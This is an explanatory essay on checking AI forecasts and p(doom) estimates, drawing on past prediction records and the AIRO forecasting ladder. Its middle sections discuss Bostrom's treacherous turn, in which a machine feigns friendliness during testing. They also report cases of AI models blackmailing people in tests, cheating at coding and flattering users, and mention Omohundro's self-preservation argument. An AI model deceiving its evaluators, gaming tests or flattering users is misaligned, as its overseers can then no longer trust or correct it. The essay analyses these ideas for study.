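Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but many older forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) looks for lessons in them and sorts predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans, and general claims about AI, such as that it is impossible. The argument for building a friendly AI first mixes these types, since it can include both a date ("superintelligence by 2030") and a plan ("we can make a friendly one first").

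They also listed six methods people use to make predictions: models of cause and effect, trend extrapolation, comparison with past cases, philosophical argument, expert judgment and non-expert judgment.

A collection of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 included 95 that said when AI would arrive. The analysis left out dates after 2100. The experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so expertise made no visible difference. More than a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the ones that had already failed followed the same pattern. The data did not support the popular joke that futurists always predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

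Research on expertise would lead us to expect this poor record. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks with none. Forecasting the arrival of AI has nearly every feature that makes experts unreliable.

The two earliest case studies show why predictions shouldn't be judged by who made them. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as using language, forming abstractions and getting machines to improve themselves. They were the leading experts, they had built real systems, and their proposal was careful and well organized, but they were badly wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He was right that computers would have trouble with ambiguity and context, and that the optimism would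 fade, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the experts, and Armstrong and colleagues don't think better judgment about credentials would have helped. Like Dreyfus, Carrico was an outsider who ridiculed the people he criticized, but neither fact shows whether he was right.

Nine volunteers checked 172 statements from Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found 42% true or weakly true, a respectable score because many of the statements were quite specific. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should pay more attention to his model, which extends trends in computing, than to his judgment.

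Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, even one built only to play chess. A later assessment of his argument found strong support for the claim that an AI could behave this way, but concluded that further assumptions were needed to show that it very likely would. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is about how likely such behavior is, given that it is possible.

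They also proposed testing theories based on historical patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would survive. Hanson's series of growth modes does poorly, because a change in climate or a lack of coal in Europe could have shifted the start of farming or industry by centuries. Moore's law does well, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilization continued.

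They advised turning every prediction into something that could prove false, stating its hidden assumptions, breaking the problem into parts and relying on models over gut feeling. This usually leaves a weaker prediction that is more likely to be true. They also distinguished progress that needs only hard work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new idea, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when they wrote.

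Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's progress, especially in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and counts one of these problems as solved by AI in September. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

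Researchers now have data on how fast AI improves, which bears on whether a superintelligence will arrive, but they still have none on whether it would be friendly.

### Sceptical theism and the treacherous turn

Testing a machine before releasing it may not settle that question. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well during testing so that it will be released, then turns on people once it is strong enough to win. John Danaher, summarizing the argument on the IEET site, compares it to one that some theologians make.

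According to the usual argument from evil, if a child's terrible suffering seems to serve no greater good, it probably serves none, and a good God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that God's mind is so far beyond ours that how things seem to us is no guide, and that the suffering may be necessary for some good people can't understand.

This protects belief in God but creates serious problems. If people can't tell what God's reasons might be, they can't know that God isn't lying in scripture. They also can't be sure they have a duty to help a bleeding child they find tied to a tree, because there might be an unknown reason for the child to suffer.

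Bostrom's warning blocks a similar inference, from "the machine seems friendly" to "the machine is friendly", again because the machine's mind would be far greater than ours. Danaher thinks the warning also has a drawback. Bostrom expected that a machine would at some moment first understand that it should deceive people, and might then quickly hide this understanding. Danaher wrote that for all anyone knew, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson had already passed that moment and was playing dumb. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the review of predictions, objected that people know enough about how such systems work to rule this out. Danaher conceded the point about Watson but still suspected that nobody would know what to look for in a more advanced machine.

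Danaher concluded that either the argument is absurd, because it makes all testing worthless, or Bostrom is right and people should seriously consider shutting down every such project. He was fairly sympathetic to Bostrom but did not choose between the two conclusions.

Under Bayes' rule, good behavior is evidence that a machine is friendly unless a hostile machine would always behave just as well. Suppose a friendly machine passes every test, and a hostile one passes 90% of the time because it sometimes slips up. Someone who starts with a 50% chance that the machine is hostile should lower it to 47% after one pass and, if the slips are independent, to 11% after 20. If the hostile machine slips up only 1% of the time, 20 passes lower the chance to 45%. If it never slips up, the chance stays at 50%. Since passing tests doesn't raise the chance in any of these cases, anyone who thinks the machine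 is 95% likely to be hostile must have got that figure from some other argument.

This also suggests testing machines while they are still bad at lying, and looking at how they work as well as what they do. Neither will reassure someone who expects the change to come suddenly in a machine that nobody can inspect.

### "More theology than science"

Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who later debated Kokotajlo, make the charge much more forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They wrote it on behalf of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Their argument doesn't depend on that stake, however.

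Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares make confident predictions about machines that don't exist yet but no testable predictions about current ones. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly words from a chatbot are weak evidence, because its makers trained it to produce them, and that many different goals could lead a machine to act nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also have many motives, and the cookies might be poisoned, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence.

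They call the book's method "more theology than science" because, they argue, it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about an all-powerful being, supported by parables and ending in the last days. They don't consider belief in a flat Earth theological, though it is false, because it starts from something people observe. Carrico had compared the movement's content, rather than its method, to religion.

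As some evidence for their view, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding or flattered users, and one in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They argue that we should expect such behavior if AI has alien drives, but not if making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that Hitler was human and that all of these cases are examples of bad human behavior.

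But that exchange weakens the charge of unfalsifiability. Barnett and colleagues say that polite chatbots count against the theory. If so, the theory makes predictions and has done badly on one of them, and they can't also say that no observation bears on it. The cookie example has a weakness too. People trust coworkers because they have known a great many, almost none of them poisoners, and nobody has that experience with superintelligences.

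Barnett and colleagues also make a testable claim. They expect training to give an AI roughly the motives its developers intend, much as a child raised to think that charging interest is wrong will usually grow up thinking so. Their reason is that training adjusts every connection in an AI, while evolution could shape human motives only through genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life. Anthropic's experiments on teaching models good conduct are directly relevant, and had mixed results.

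### What would change a believer's mind

Defenders of the argument reply that a theory can be tested only against a rival. People who expected AI soon, and expected it to pursue goals on its own, made predictions that many others rejected, and much of what they expected has happened. A different opponent also expects powerful independent machines but thinks things will turn out fine. These two views differ only about the final outcome and predict much the same events before it, so if one is untestable, the other is as well.

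This is a fair answer to someone confident that everything will be fine. It doesn't work against someone who says only that nobody knows, and it can't justify a p(doom) of 95%. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but the difficulty of testing it is a reason to give it modest odds.

Believers have named some things that would surprise them. For Yudkowsky, one is two years of ordinary life after an AI passes his Turing test. Soares warns only about present methods, so a real understanding of how training shapes a machine's goals would presumably lower his estimate. He and Yudkowsky also cite cheating and blackmail by AI models as evidence of alien drives. If new models stopped doing both, even when they could not tell they were being tested, their behavior would start to count as evidence against such drives.

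Alexander Kruel, who asked the Singularity Institute for its formula, argued in the comments on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* that if civilizations often built machines that consumed everything in reach, astronomers should see the damage. They see none, and he took this as a sign that unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous risk. This ingenious test doesn't require anyone to build anything, but the sky would look just as empty if there were no other civilizations.

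Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for tests more systematically in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 22 people and searched for nearer-term events that would change either side's estimate. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions meant to be informative about the risk. A believer who says in advance which answers would lower his estimate, and by how much, has answered the main part of the objection.

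### The case for using numbers anyway

Michael Anissimov, who defended the institute against Carrico in 2007, later answered critics who thought its numbers absurd. In a reply that a reader quoted in the same discussion, he wrote that people took the numbers too seriously, as if a figure were a claim to certainty. A phrase like "pretty likely" expresses the same guess, but anyone who wants to revise it in light of evidence must first turn it into a probability. He had valued experts on The Uncertain Future whose estimates could be "recorded, checked, and updated with evidence", and he urged futurists to risk being wrong.

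He is right that people who use vague words are still guessing. Another reader, who broadly sympathized with the institute, admitted that the numbers came from intuition and that mathematics couldn't make them anything more. Shendruk means the same thing by "a hunch with a percent sign", but she thinks that's a reason to ignore the number.

People can interpret the same numerical estimate very differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague fears.

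Still, people can't avoid weighing the risk when they act. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the disaster is more than 0.2% likely. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than 0.2%, even if she never names a figure. She doesn't need to choose between 1% and 10%, because the measure is worth buying at either figure. A rough range is often enough, and people can argue about whether it falls above or below the threshold.

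*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends numerical estimates. It argues that probabilities let people keep track of who has been right about AI, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for forecasts of AI's progress, but they doubt estimates for events that have no track record.

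### Forecasting a ladder of smaller harms

Forecasters can extend the record by asking about disasters that are small enough to observe. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which has AI models forecast harms of many sizes. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a scale of harms whose top step is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Lower steps include human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI acts against its makers' intentions. A harm can reach a step through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. For example, one step is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

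Four leading models make the forecasts, and AIRO reports the median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits a probability with a short explanation. The exercise runs every week. These were the first published figures for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity:

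| Period | AI is the direct cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Harford gives the AI figure for 2050 as less than 5%. The forecasts change weekly, so it may have fallen before he wrote. The four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for that date. The institute's human experts had given 2% on a similar question, and 5% for 2100, so the AI estimates are higher overall.

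People can learn much more from the lower steps than from the top one. Suppose one theory gives a 40% chance of an AI incident that kills 1,000 people by 2030, and a rival theory gives it 5%. People will be alive to see whether it happens. If it does, the odds shift toward the first theory by a factor of eight, compared with the factor of 1.1 from everyone surviving to 2036. If it doesn't, they shift toward the second by a factor of about 1.6.

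Success on the lower steps of the ladder doesn't guarantee success at the top. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in deaths caused by AI would describe today's technology, while people are worried about a future one. The ladder suits theories in which harm grows gradually. Someone who expects a treacherous turn expects to see little harm on the lower steps until it is too late, so they would learn little from a decade without much harm. They would also hesitate to ask AI models how dangerous AI is.

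AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which is some reason to trust their estimates there. They are less proven on conditional questions. Alexander reports that the models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on these. Researchers there are now using a strategy game, which they can replay with a single change, to test how well AI predicts cause and effect.

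Forecasters also keep underestimating AI progress. When each of AIRO's models assumed faster progress over the next six months than it had forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. If the models underestimate progress as other forecasters have, their own answers imply that AIRO's 0.47% is too low.

The models are also not independent of the people whose guesses they might improve on. They were trained on human writing, and their searches can turn up the published medians. Narayanan and Kapoor had already worried that human forecasters would start from the 2022 figures and adjust them slightly. If the models do the same, agreement between AIRO and a panel of experts would mostly reflect the models' exposure to the panel's report.

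### A checklist for any estimate

1. What event does the figure cover, by what date and under what conditions? Two figures that differ on any of these don't disagree.
2. Did somebody count cases, use a tested model or make a judgment? Decimal places don't turn a judgment into a measurement.
3. How far does the figure move with another reference class, another way of asking or a different list of steps? If it moves tenfold, quote the range.
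4. How has the forecaster done on similar questions? A good record on elections or mathematics tests says little about extinction.
5. What could happen in the next few years that would lower the estimate, and what would raise it? Be suspicious if the forecaster can answer only half of this.
6. Would the argument be as convincing from somebody else? Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, or from the Unabomber.
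7. What decision depends on the figure, and at what probability would the decision change? If the whole plausible range is on one side of that threshold, a more precise estimate isn't worth waiting for.
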